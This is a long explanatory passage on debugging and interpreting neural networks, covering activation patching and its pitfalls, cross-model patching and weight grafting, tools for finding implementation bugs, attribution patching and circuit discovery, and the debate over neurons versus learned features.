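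Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a useful direction will normally overlap with directions the next matrix ignores, so removing the overlap is a bad test. Even the third unit of the small network fails this test. Removing the ignored part changes its direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

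That calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network it defeats the objection, because a swap along the rescaled vector gives exactly 5. The supposedly illusory direction reduces to the same vector, so it also gives 5. The test therefore fails too, because it can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output.

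The reply is stronger on the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues argue that an intervention that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. They note that the logit difference can halve while the right answer's probability moves only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three shifts of that size would flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may work only for that pair, so Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others.

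The two groups' measurements agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the trained direction flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The groups disagree about whether the MLP result deserves a warning. For someone looking for the source of a failure, I think it does, because the edit shows a way to influence the answer rather than where the model got it. Swapping the whole component as well is an easy precaution, and here the −8% would have been a reason to doubt the MLP result.

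### Activations outside the normal range

The vector (3, 2, 1) cannot occur in an ordinary run of the small network, because the second unit is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often create such vectors, even when every number in them comes from a real run.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its normal values fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the edge. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping individual numbers will eventually produce a vector outside the normal range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found abnormal vectors in practice with three common methods,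 including a version of DAS.

An abnormal vector is harmless if the difference has no effect on the later layers, but it can also mislead. In another small network, which sorts inputs into classes A and B, the researchers shift an input from B towards A by adding the average difference between the classes. The network then answers A, but in one of the two cases they work through, it does so only because a neuron fires that is silent on every normal input of either class. The experiment therefore seems to confirm an explanation of how the network recognises class A, even though the network uses a different mechanism on normal inputs.

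The damage may also remain hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. The network still classifies the patched input as A when that number is below 0.75, but as C when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, no context value below 1 could produce C. An engineer who tested a repair in only one context could miss the damage.

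To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues train each DAS direction with an added penalty that pulls patched vectors towards the average of normal vectors with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to normal ones without reducing interchange accuracy. They stress that the penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

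An engineer can also check each patch as it happens. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. The library records the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's normal activations and measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the library flags any activation with D above 2. If the patch also changes the result by at least 10% of the original difference, the library labels it "pernicious". For normally distributed data with 768 dimensions, D is typically about √768, or 28, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly every ordinary activation unless the software rescales D. Meeting the 10% threshold doesn't prove that a patch has activated a hidden pathway, because patching the real cause would also have a large effect.

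Matched prompts help because each activation then comes from a normal run. But a clean activation at "bank" can still conflict with the corrupted activations around it. This is similar to the spoofing that Li and Janson describe for ablation.

### What the prompt pair decides in advance

Swapping two identical activations changes nothing, so patching can find only what differs between the two prompts. It misses components that behave the same in both runs, even if the answer depends heavily on them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark and its location, while patching from the Italian version of the prompt locates those that represent the language.

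Small changes to the pair can affect the result. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of GPT-2 small's three Name Movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every combination of method and metric detected all three.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found a similar dependence on word order. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and looked for heads through which the counts affect the answer. They scored each set of heads by ablating it and by patching it in both directions. With all the Bs first, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect, and patching it gave an average recovery score of 0.97. With all the Cs first, ablating even 12 heads removed only 66% of the effect,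 and patching them gave a score of 0.76. Sets of eight heads chosen for one order scored anywhere from −0.84 to +0.89 when patched in another.

Heads selected on one set of prompts can still matter for other inputs, however. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only the symbol prompts, then ablated them on a different task, in which the model judged from written reports which of two claims had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random sets of heads from the same layers.

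In the example with "rod" and "net", both prompts contain "fishing". If a head moves information about that word to "bank" equally well in both runs, patching the head will give a recovery of 0, even though the correct reading may depend on it. The engineer could find that head by comparing the "net" prompt with one about a mortgage, for which the right answer to "Is it a financial institution?" is different. This experiment would show how the model normally uses context to choose a sense of "bank", but not why it fails on "rod".

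If the model misreads "bank" after every mention of fishing, no prompt that mentions fishing can serve as the clean prompt. The engineer would have to use a different hint that works, such as "I am holding a canoe paddle." Patching could then show how information from "paddle" reaches "bank", but information from "fishing" may normally take another route.

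## Comparing and swapping parts with a second model

Activation patching within one model requires a prompt that the model gets right. With a second model, an engineer can instead run the failing prompt through both models and compare their activations. If the second model is a trusted implementation of the same network with the same weights, any difference larger than rounding is an error. When the weights differ, a difference in activations is not necessarily the cause of the failure.

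### Searching for the first difference

The same Gemma 3 model mispriced a sandwich order in vLLM but not in Hugging Face Transformers. An engineer can record the residual stream after every layer in both implementations and look for the first layer where they disagree. That layer turned a correct input into a wrong output, so the fault must be inside it. Comparing its attention and MLP blocks in the same way narrows the search.

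The engineer can find the faulty layer by binary search instead of checking the layers in order. Suppose the model has 64 layers and the fault is in layer 23. The streams match up to layer 22 and differ from layer 23 onwards, because every later layer computes from a stream that is already wrong. The engineer can find the fault with six comparisons, after layers 32, 16, 24, 20, 22 and 23, because each one rules out half of the remaining layers. A model with twice as many layers would need one more comparison.

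Halving saves the most time when each comparison takes work. With ordinary hooks, one run of each program can record all 64 streams, and the engineer can read down the list. CUDA graphs, which replay recorded GPU operations, are harder to inspect. NVIDIA's *Debugging Strategies* recommends first fixing the random seed and running the same input with and without the graph. If the results differ, the engineer puts a smaller part of the model in the graph, runs the rest without it, and repeats until the graph contains only the operation that causes the difference. Halving is worthwhile here because each attempt requires a new recording.

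### Telling a bug from a rounding error

Two correct implementations can also disagree slightly because computers round numbers. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. If a program rounds after every step, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A program that spreads training over many GPUs adds the same numbers in a different order from a program on one GPU, so it produces many such differences. The engineer has to decide which differences are too large to be harmless.

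*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that compares a training program running on several GPUs with a trusted one running on a single device. Both programs start from the same weights and process the same data for one training step.

1. Match the tensors. TTrace labels each tensor with the training step, the batch, the kind of tensor and the name of its module. GPUs that hold different layers may each number their own from 0, so TTrace converts these numbers to the ones in the single-device program. It also joins tensors that are split across GPUs and checks that the pieces neither overlap nor leave gaps.
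2. Measure the differences. If A is the reference tensor and B the one under test, the relative error is ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. For A = (3, 4) and B = (3, 4.5), it is 0.5/5 = 0.1.
3. Set the thresholds. TTrace runs the trusted program a second time with its input changed at random by about one rounding step. The amount by which each tensor changes between these two runs shows how much difference rounding alone could cause there.
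4. Isolate the module. TTrace overwrites the input of every module, in both programs, with the same generated values. An error in one module can then no longer reach the next, so only the faulty module still disagrees.

A single threshold for the whole network would not work, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and many programs use different number formats in different places. NVIDIA's guide compares results with a relative tolerance of 0.01%, which suits a CUDA graph because it should replay the same operations. In a BF16 program, however, almost any rounding difference would exceed that tolerance, because neighbouring BF16 numbers differ by about 0.4% or more.

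Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that the expected rounding error in the activations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers if no layer greatly amplifies small changes in its input. They show that newly initialised transformer layers very probably meet this condition. In tests with 128 layers, rounding errors stayed within a small multiple of BF16's precision, while the two bugs they plotted caused errors about 100 times that precision.

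One of these bugs selected the wrong word embeddings when several GPUs shared the embedding table. The training loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from the correct program's. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, using a single step.

Halving can fail on a bug like this one, whose error was large in the first few layers and then shrank as the correct layers above absorbed some of it. If an error falls below the threshold by the middle of the network, the two models appear to match there, and the engineer searches the wrong half. Reading the list from the first layer avoids this problem, and so does overwriting the inputs, which tests each module on its own.

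Jiang, Fu and colleagues collected 11 known bugs from the issue pages of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models, and a companion library, TransformerEngine. TTrace detected all 11 and found three more in the latest releases. NVIDIA confirmed the new bugs. Eight of the 14 bugs affected only the gradients, so an engineer who compared only activations would have missed them. Gradients flow from the last layer back to the first, so the search for the first difference in them has to start at the last layer.

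TTrace needs a trusted program that fits on one device, so users often have to test a smaller version of the model. If TTrace finds no bug, that result applies only to the settings used in that run. The bug in the sandwich example was in a server that runs trained models, and the researchers leave that use of TTrace to future work.

### Comparing logs instead of tensors

PyTorch has a lighter tool for comparing two runs on the same machine. *DebugMode*, by Pawakapan and Yu, explains how to log every operation PyTorch executes, together with a hash of its inputs and outputs. Each hash is a single number computed from a whole tensor, so the log takes far less space than the tensors would. The default hash is the sum of the absolute values of the tensor's entries, so nearly equal tensors have nearly equal hashes, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely when its input changes slightly.

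Pawakapan and Yu give an example in which a function adds relu(x) and cos(x), and a deliberately faulty compiler setting replaces the cosine with a sine. They run the function with and without compilation and compare the logs. The hashes first differ at the line where the ordinary run has `cos` and the compiled run has `sin`. DebugMode also records the inputs and outputs of the fused GPU operations that PyTorch's compiler generates, but it can't show values that exist only inside one of those operations. It requires PyTorch 2.10 or later and is still a prototype.

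Equal hashes don't guarantee equal tensors. The default hash of both (1, −2) and (2, 1) is 3, so a bug that only reorders entries or flips their signs would not show up until a later operation made the hashes differ. An engineer who finds the first differing line should therefore also compare the full tensors just before it.

### Looking for faults without a reference

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) introduced an earlier tool to try to locate faults in training programs without a trusted version to compare against. The tool monitors each layer's outputs and weight updates during training, along with the loss and accuracy. It checks for symptoms such as infinite values, weights that stop changing and a loss that starts to rise, then reports the layer and whether the problem arose in the forward or backward pass.

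Wardat and colleagues tested DeepLocalize on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It detected 34 of the faults and localised 21. The best built-in check in Keras, the library these programs used, detected 32, but none of the Keras checks localised any. In one program with the wrong loss function, DeepLocalize correctly pointed to the backward pass of the second layer, but the developer would still have had to infer that the loss function was responsible.

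Later tools did much worse in an independent test. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four of them, including a successor to DeepLocalize, on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen of the faults were artificial. The other nine were the only ones of 58 published faults that earlier researchers could reliably reproduce. The main measure was recall, the share of a program's known faults that a tool named. The best tool, DeepFD, averaged only 0.31. Another tool, UMLAUT, recommended changing the last layer's activation function to softmax in 20 of the 22 programs, although 73% of those already used it.

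Part of the problem was that the answer key accepted only one fix per program. If a network trains badly because of its learning rate, changing the optimiser may work just as well as correcting the rate. Humbatova and colleagues therefore searched for other fixes by changing one setting at a time. They trained each version ten times and accepted it if it performed at least as well, on average, as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each artificial fault and 28 for each real one. With these included, DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61, and the other three tools scored between 0.20 and 0.39.

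The higher figure somewhat overstates DeepFD's accuracy. The researchers scored each tool against whichever accepted fix gave it the highest recall, so adding fixes could never lower the score. On the artificial faults, DeepFD usually named three or four of the five fault types it can recognise, which makes a match with some accepted fix fairly likely. The alternative fixes are still real, however, and if several changes repair a program equally well, nobody can say which one corrects "the" fault.

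### Patching activations from another model

Searching for the first difference doesn't work when the two models have different weights. A fine-tuned model, one trained further on a particular kind of data, usually differs slightly from its original at every layer, even on prompts that both answer correctly. To find out which differences matter, an engineer has to swap parts between the models and measure the effect.

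In cross-model activation patching, the engineer runs the same prompt through both models and copies a component's activation from one into the other. Suppose a base model misreads "bank" in the fishing prompt and a fine-tuned version reads it correctly. The engineer can copy one head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model and calculate the recovery with the same formula used for patching between two prompts. This works even if the base model misreads "bank" in every fishing prompt and so can't produce a clean run on any of them.

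*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies a model trained on contradictory biographies of the same people. It takes activations from a reference model that started from the same base but was trained on one consistent biography per person. It doesn't take them from a prompt about another person with the same attribute, because that would bring in information about the wrong person.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic improved its performance on an unrelated task. Each model read descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and was asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reached 82%.

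The researchers had already identified four groups of attention heads that do this task. Some find the position of the right object in the prompt and pass it on. The last group, the Value Fetchers, uses that position to look up the object and output its name. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from either fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy substantially.

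The Value Fetchers come last in the chain and write the answer almost directly into the output, so copying their activations also copies the benefit of every earlier improvement. This result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the Value Fetchers themselves. The result for the position heads is more informative, because Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers still had to use the position they received. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both extra heads and better encoding by the shared heads contributed.

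### Grafting weights

An engineer can copy a component's weights instead of its activations to find out which component changed. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version each have two layers and receive the input 1. In the base model, layer 1 multiplies its input by 1 and layer 2 multiplies by 2, so the output is 2. Fine-tuning changes layer 1 to multiply by 3, so the output becomes 6.

| Change to the base model | Output |
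|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Copy the activation of layer 2 from the fine-tuned model | 6 |
| Copy the weights of layer 2 | 2 |
| Copy the weights of layer 1 | 6 |

Copying the activation of layer 2 reproduces the fine-tuned result, although that layer is the same in both models. Copying weights, which researchers call grafting, gives the correct answer because the grafted layer still receives the base model's input, so any change in the output must come from the layer itself. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction, using swapped weights to find the source of a behaviour and swapped activations to follow the signal from there.

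Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, use the method to find out where a fine-tuned model retrieves a new fact. A standard graft creates one mixed model and uses it for the whole prompt. In their version, each component c can switch weights from token to token:

weights of c at token t = fine-tuned weights if γ(c, t) = 1, original weights if γ(c, t) = 0

The engineer chooses the values of γ. For example, if the engineer sets γ to 1 for every component at one token, the fine-tuned model processes that token and the original model processes the rest. Later tokens can still attend to the keys and values that the fine-tuned model computed for that token.

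Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL, on 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. The models then had to complete sentences that named one actor by giving the name of the other. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy close to zero, about the same as the original model's.

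This suggests that the model can use the new fact by two routes. It can add the fact to the residual stream while processing the first actor's name, which the researchers call enrichment, and it can retrieve the fact at the last token, which they call recall. For some models and sentences, either route alone was enough. This resembles the OR case in activation patching, where disabling one of two redundant components does no visible harm.

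The researchers then looked for the components behind recall. For this they needed a comparison model that could do the task but lacked the facts. Because a model trained on "A starred with B" often can't complete "B starred with", they trained one model on a single direction and another on both, then grafted parts of the second into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the ability came from the MLP blocks in the last quarter of the layers and from the matrices in those layers that project the attention heads' results back into the residual stream.

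In earlier ablation experiments, disabling attention harmed the recall of facts more than disabling MLP blocks did. This is compatible with the graft result, because the model needs attention to bring the actor's name to the last token, but a model that has already learned the task can acquire a new fact mostly through its MLP blocks. The graft is more relevant for an engineer who wants to know what changed between a working version and a failing one.

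Grafts can also disrupt a model. Nief and colleagues found that a model with mixed weights sometimes put most of its probability on common words such as "the", so they counted an answer as correct if it was among the five most probable tokens, a fairly lenient standard. When they fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, the same two positions together still restored most of the performance, but each route alone was weaker.

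### Swapping layers between base and instruct models

An engineer can also graft whole layers from one model into another. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with the base and instruct versions of three models. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions. Each model had to revise a text until it had an exact number of words and contained certain phrases. After each attempt, a program reported how many words to add or remove and which phrases were missing. The model could make up to eight revisions.

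The researchers copied weights from the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B into the base version and first tested single edits on 96 prompts. They counted an edit as in the right direction if it lengthened a text that was too short or shortened one that was too long.

| Instruct weights copied into the base model | Edits in the right direction |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0% |
| Final normalisation and unembedding | 46.9% |
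| Layers 8–15 | 59.4% |
| Both | 81.25% |

The model with both grafts succeeded in only 10 of 120 complete tasks (about 8%), although the graft looks like a successful repair on this measure. The full instruct model succeeded in 79% of a larger set of 480 tasks.

The main reason seems to be the size of the edits. For a requested change of c words and an actual change of a words, the researchers scored each edit as

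score = −min(|a/c − 1|, 10)

A perfect edit scores 0 and an unchanged word count scores −1. If the target is 10 more words and the model adds 40, the direction is right but the score is −3, which is worse than making no change. The model with both grafts scored 0.27 lower on average than the base model. In another test, the base model left the word count unchanged about half the time, so some of the gain in direction may have come from changing it more often.

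Copying activations had a similar result. The researchers copied the instruct model's residual stream at the tokens of the feedback message into the base model's run. The share of edits in the right direction rose by 21 to 29 percentage points, but the size of the edits got worse.

A linear probe on the base model's final layer could tell whether the text was too long or too short with 90.1% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the instruct model. The base model therefore had the basic information, and the two models apparently differed in how they used it. An engineer who had measured only the direction of single edits would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

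The researchers also made the opposite swap, copying base weights into the instruct model. In Gemma 2 9B, doing this to layers 31–41 reduced success from 32.5% to 9.6%. This drop doesn't show that these layers contain the ability to revise, because copying the instruct version of them into the base model, together with the output weights, left it at 1 success in 120. Copying layers 21–30 raised the number to 11, but this result was exploratory and the researchers had not finished confirming it.

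Using base weights in layers 31–41 also left the final texts an average of 119 words further from the target. This much damage suggests that the swap disrupted the model generally, as replacing 11 of 42 layers easily might. For comparison, the researchers copied a scattered set of layers from Gemma's instruct model into the base model with the output weights, and edits in the right direction rose from 51.0% to 63.5%. Copying layers 21–30 instead raised the figure to 74.0%. More than half of that improvement therefore did not depend on choosing layers 21–30.

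### Matching layer numbers

All these swaps assume that a component has the same function in both models, but there is little reason to expect this when the architectures differ. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, Qwen3 8B has 36 and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so layer 20 is at a different relative depth in each. Jiang, Liu and colleagues do not assume that matching layer ranges have matching functions. Based on their screening tests, they selected layers for closer study in the first half of Llama and Qwen but in the second half of Gemma.

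Two models can have the same number of layers without their neurons or internal directions matching. If an engineer exchanges two neurons in an MLP block, along with their input and output weights, the block's output stays the same because it is a sum of the neurons' contributions. The numbering of neurons is therefore arbitrary, and neuron 7 in one model may have the same function as neuron 2,000 in another that started from different random weights. The directions a model uses in the residual stream are also arbitrary. Suppose one model represents the river sense of "bank" as (1, 0) and the money sense as (0, 1), and another model does the reverse. Copying the river vector from the first model into the second would insert the money sense.

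Models that share a starting point are more likely to match, because fine-tuning begins with the same neurons and directions and often changes them only a little. Prakash and colleagues tested this on the box task. They kept the 72 heads they had identified in Llama-7B and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. In the two arithmetic models, this preserved 88% and 89% of the full accuracy, and each group of heads still had the same role. The patches also worked, which the researchers note was not guaranteed, because the fine-tuned models could have encoded the information in quite different directions.

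Longer or more varied training could weaken the match between two models' internal representations, so an engineer should check it for each pair. One way is to choose prompts that both models answer correctly and copy the whole residual stream at a middle layer from one model to the other. If the receiving model then answers incorrectly, the two models probably represent information differently at that layer, and a failed patch there is weak evidence about which component caused the original error.

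## Searching thousands of components and checking the result

Each activation patch takes one forward pass, so the time a search takes depends on how finely the engineer divides the network. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 102,400 combinations of head and position on a prompt of 100 tokens. At the speed Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured, about a third of a second for 32 prompts, patching them all takes about 18 minutes. The model also has 14,336 neurons per layer, or about 46 million combinations of neuron and position, which would take five and a half days to patch for a single pair of prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of neuron and position combinations at 2.7 billion for the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

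### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating the effects of all these patches at once. Let m(a) be the logit difference in the corrupted run when one activation has the value a and the later layers compute from it. Exact patching measures m(a clean) − m(a corrupted). Over a short distance, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so

m(a clean) − m(a corrupted) ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) · ∇m

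This is a first-order Taylor approximation. The gradient ∇m, measured in the corrupted run, lists how fast the logit difference changes with each entry of the activation. If restoring the clean value changes an activation from (1, 2) to (3, 1), and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.0.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, gives the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Attribution patching therefore needs only two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 120,000 combinations of head and position. Patching each one separately would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of four, because a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

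The approximation fails when the change is large or the function curves sharply. Nanda compared it with exact patching on GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The estimates were good for attention heads and most whole blocks, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Residual-stream patches can be run exactly because there are few of them, only 3,200 for a model with 32 layers and 100 positions.

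Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s depends on the match between query and key. Suppose s is 8 in the starting run and −1 in the other. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.27, a change of −0.73. But the curve's slope at 8 is only 0.0003, so attribution patching estimates a change of just −0.003. The researchers fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

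The approximation can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total of 0.2. If the approximation exaggerates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 0 and the head falls to the bottom of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This helps because an accidental cancellation is unlikely to occur in every repetition.

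Attribution patching works best as a filter for choosing which components to patch exactly. A false alarm wastes one patch, but the engineer may never return to a component that the filter missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch the highest-ranked components exactly, then patch random groups of the rest to estimate whether any large effects remain. The approximation can also help with self-repair. Nanda reports that it tends to flag backup heads in GPT-2 small, although an exact patch may show no effect because other components compensate fully.

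### Searching for connections

A list of important components doesn't show how they work together. For that, researchers search for edges, the paths from one component's output to a later component's input. Path patching tests one edge at a time, and ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the process:

1. Start with the whole network, running on the clean prompt, and choose a threshold.
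2. Work backwards from the output. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move. If the change is below the threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until every edge has had its turn. The edges that are still clean form the circuit.

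GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 such edges, and each test takes a forward pass. Each decision also depends on earlier ones. If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, ACDC discards the one it tests first because the other still works. It then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit contains only one of the two.

Edge attribution patching estimates all the edges from one backward pass:

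score of the edge from u to v = (output of u, corrupted − output of u, clean) · (gradient of m with respect to the input of v)

It has the same weakness as attribution patching because it relies on the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs. In the saturated-attention example, the average slope at five equally spaced points, ending at −1, is 0.098. This gives an estimate of −0.88, which is much closer to the true −0.73 than the earlier estimate of −0.003. The usual version moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in steps, so five steps take about five times as much computation as one.

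The engineer then keeps the highest-scoring edges and tests the result:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(circuit) is the logit difference with everything outside the circuit replaced, and m(nothing) is the logit difference with every component replaced. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, 2.6 for the circuit and −1 with everything replaced, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. Arora and colleagues also replace the circuit itself and leave the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, faithfulness should then be near 0, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

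### Attribution graphs

An edge between two heads shows that information passes between them but not what the information means. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, present a library that builds graphs from features with readable labels. It relies on transcoders, auxiliary networks that each imitate an MLP block. A transcoder takes the block's input x and computes

z = f(W₁x + b₁), predicted output = W₂z + b₂

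The vector z often has at least 32 times as many entries as x, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one token. Each entry is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

The library combines a model with its transcoders in what Hanna and colleagues call a replacement model. It runs the prompt and holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from token embeddings and earlier features, so the library can calculate the edges of an attribution graph exactly instead of estimating them. The graph applies only to that prompt.

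To investigate why the model misread "bank", a user would load the model and transcoders and request a graph for the difference between the "no" and "yes" logits. The full graph is too dense to read, so the library prunes it. One of Hanna and colleagues' examples keeps nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output. The user can click on a feature to see which features contribute to it, group similar features, and set a feature to a new value to test whether the answer changes. In the graph for a Gemma model given "The keys on the cabinet", one feature is active at the ends of plural subjects.

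The library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the Neuronpedia website offers the graphs to users without their own hardware. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. A major omission is how the model computes attention, because the library fixes the attention weights. A graph can show that information moved from "fishing" to "bank", but not why a head attended to "fishing", or why it attended to something else in a failed run. The user has to investigate that by patching queries and keys.

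### Error nodes

Transcoders don't predict MLP outputs perfectly, so each graph also contains error nodes. An error node is the difference between an MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction at one layer and position. If the block outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1), the error is (0.5, 0). The library adds the error back so that the graph's sums match the real model.

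Suppose a "river bank" feature receives a total input of 4.0, of which 2.2 comes from a "fishing" feature, 0.6 from the embeddings and 1.2 from error nodes. The graph leaves 30% of the input unexplained. The 1.2 is part of the model's computation, so the error nodes mark a gap in the researcher's account of it, not necessarily a mistake by the model. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

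A large error node has a known layer and position, so the next step is to examine the original model there. The library's models accept ordinary TransformerLens hooks by default, so the user can patch in that MLP block's whole output from a prompt the model answers correctly. If the answer doesn't change, the error node probably matters little for this failure, though a backup component could hide its effect. If the answer does change, the user can patch the block's neurons in groups, since their contributions add up exactly to the block's output. The user can also rebuild the graph with different transcoders and see whether the error shrinks. Guessing the missing concept from the labels of nearby nodes is risky, because an error node has no label and may combine several mechanisms.

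### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers turned to learned features because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. In 2026, several groups argued that this shift was a mistake, or at least premature.

Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons or sparse autoencoder features a circuit needs to choose between forms such as "is" and "are" in Llama 3.1 8B. With the best scoring method, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, and about as compact as the feature circuits. Earlier comparisons used the entries of an MLP block's final output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times larger. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error nodes.

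In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* of how many jobs each part of a neuron has. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A neuron that seems to detect an arbitrary mixture of things has often extended to related meanings during training. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

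In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

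*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which have little in common, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

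The strongest objection so far concerns Tigges and colleagues' measure of sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched the shared expert, a block that processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons that their model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

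Another criticism is that a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not be simple on the unusual prompts that cause failures. This matters because the field set out to explain and predict behaviour in unexpected situations, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons are a poor basis for explaining the image model AlexNet, because the model spreads information across many of them. Cammarata found that architectural improvements made the last layer of another early image model much easier to interpret, and would probably attribute the AlexNet result to that model's age.

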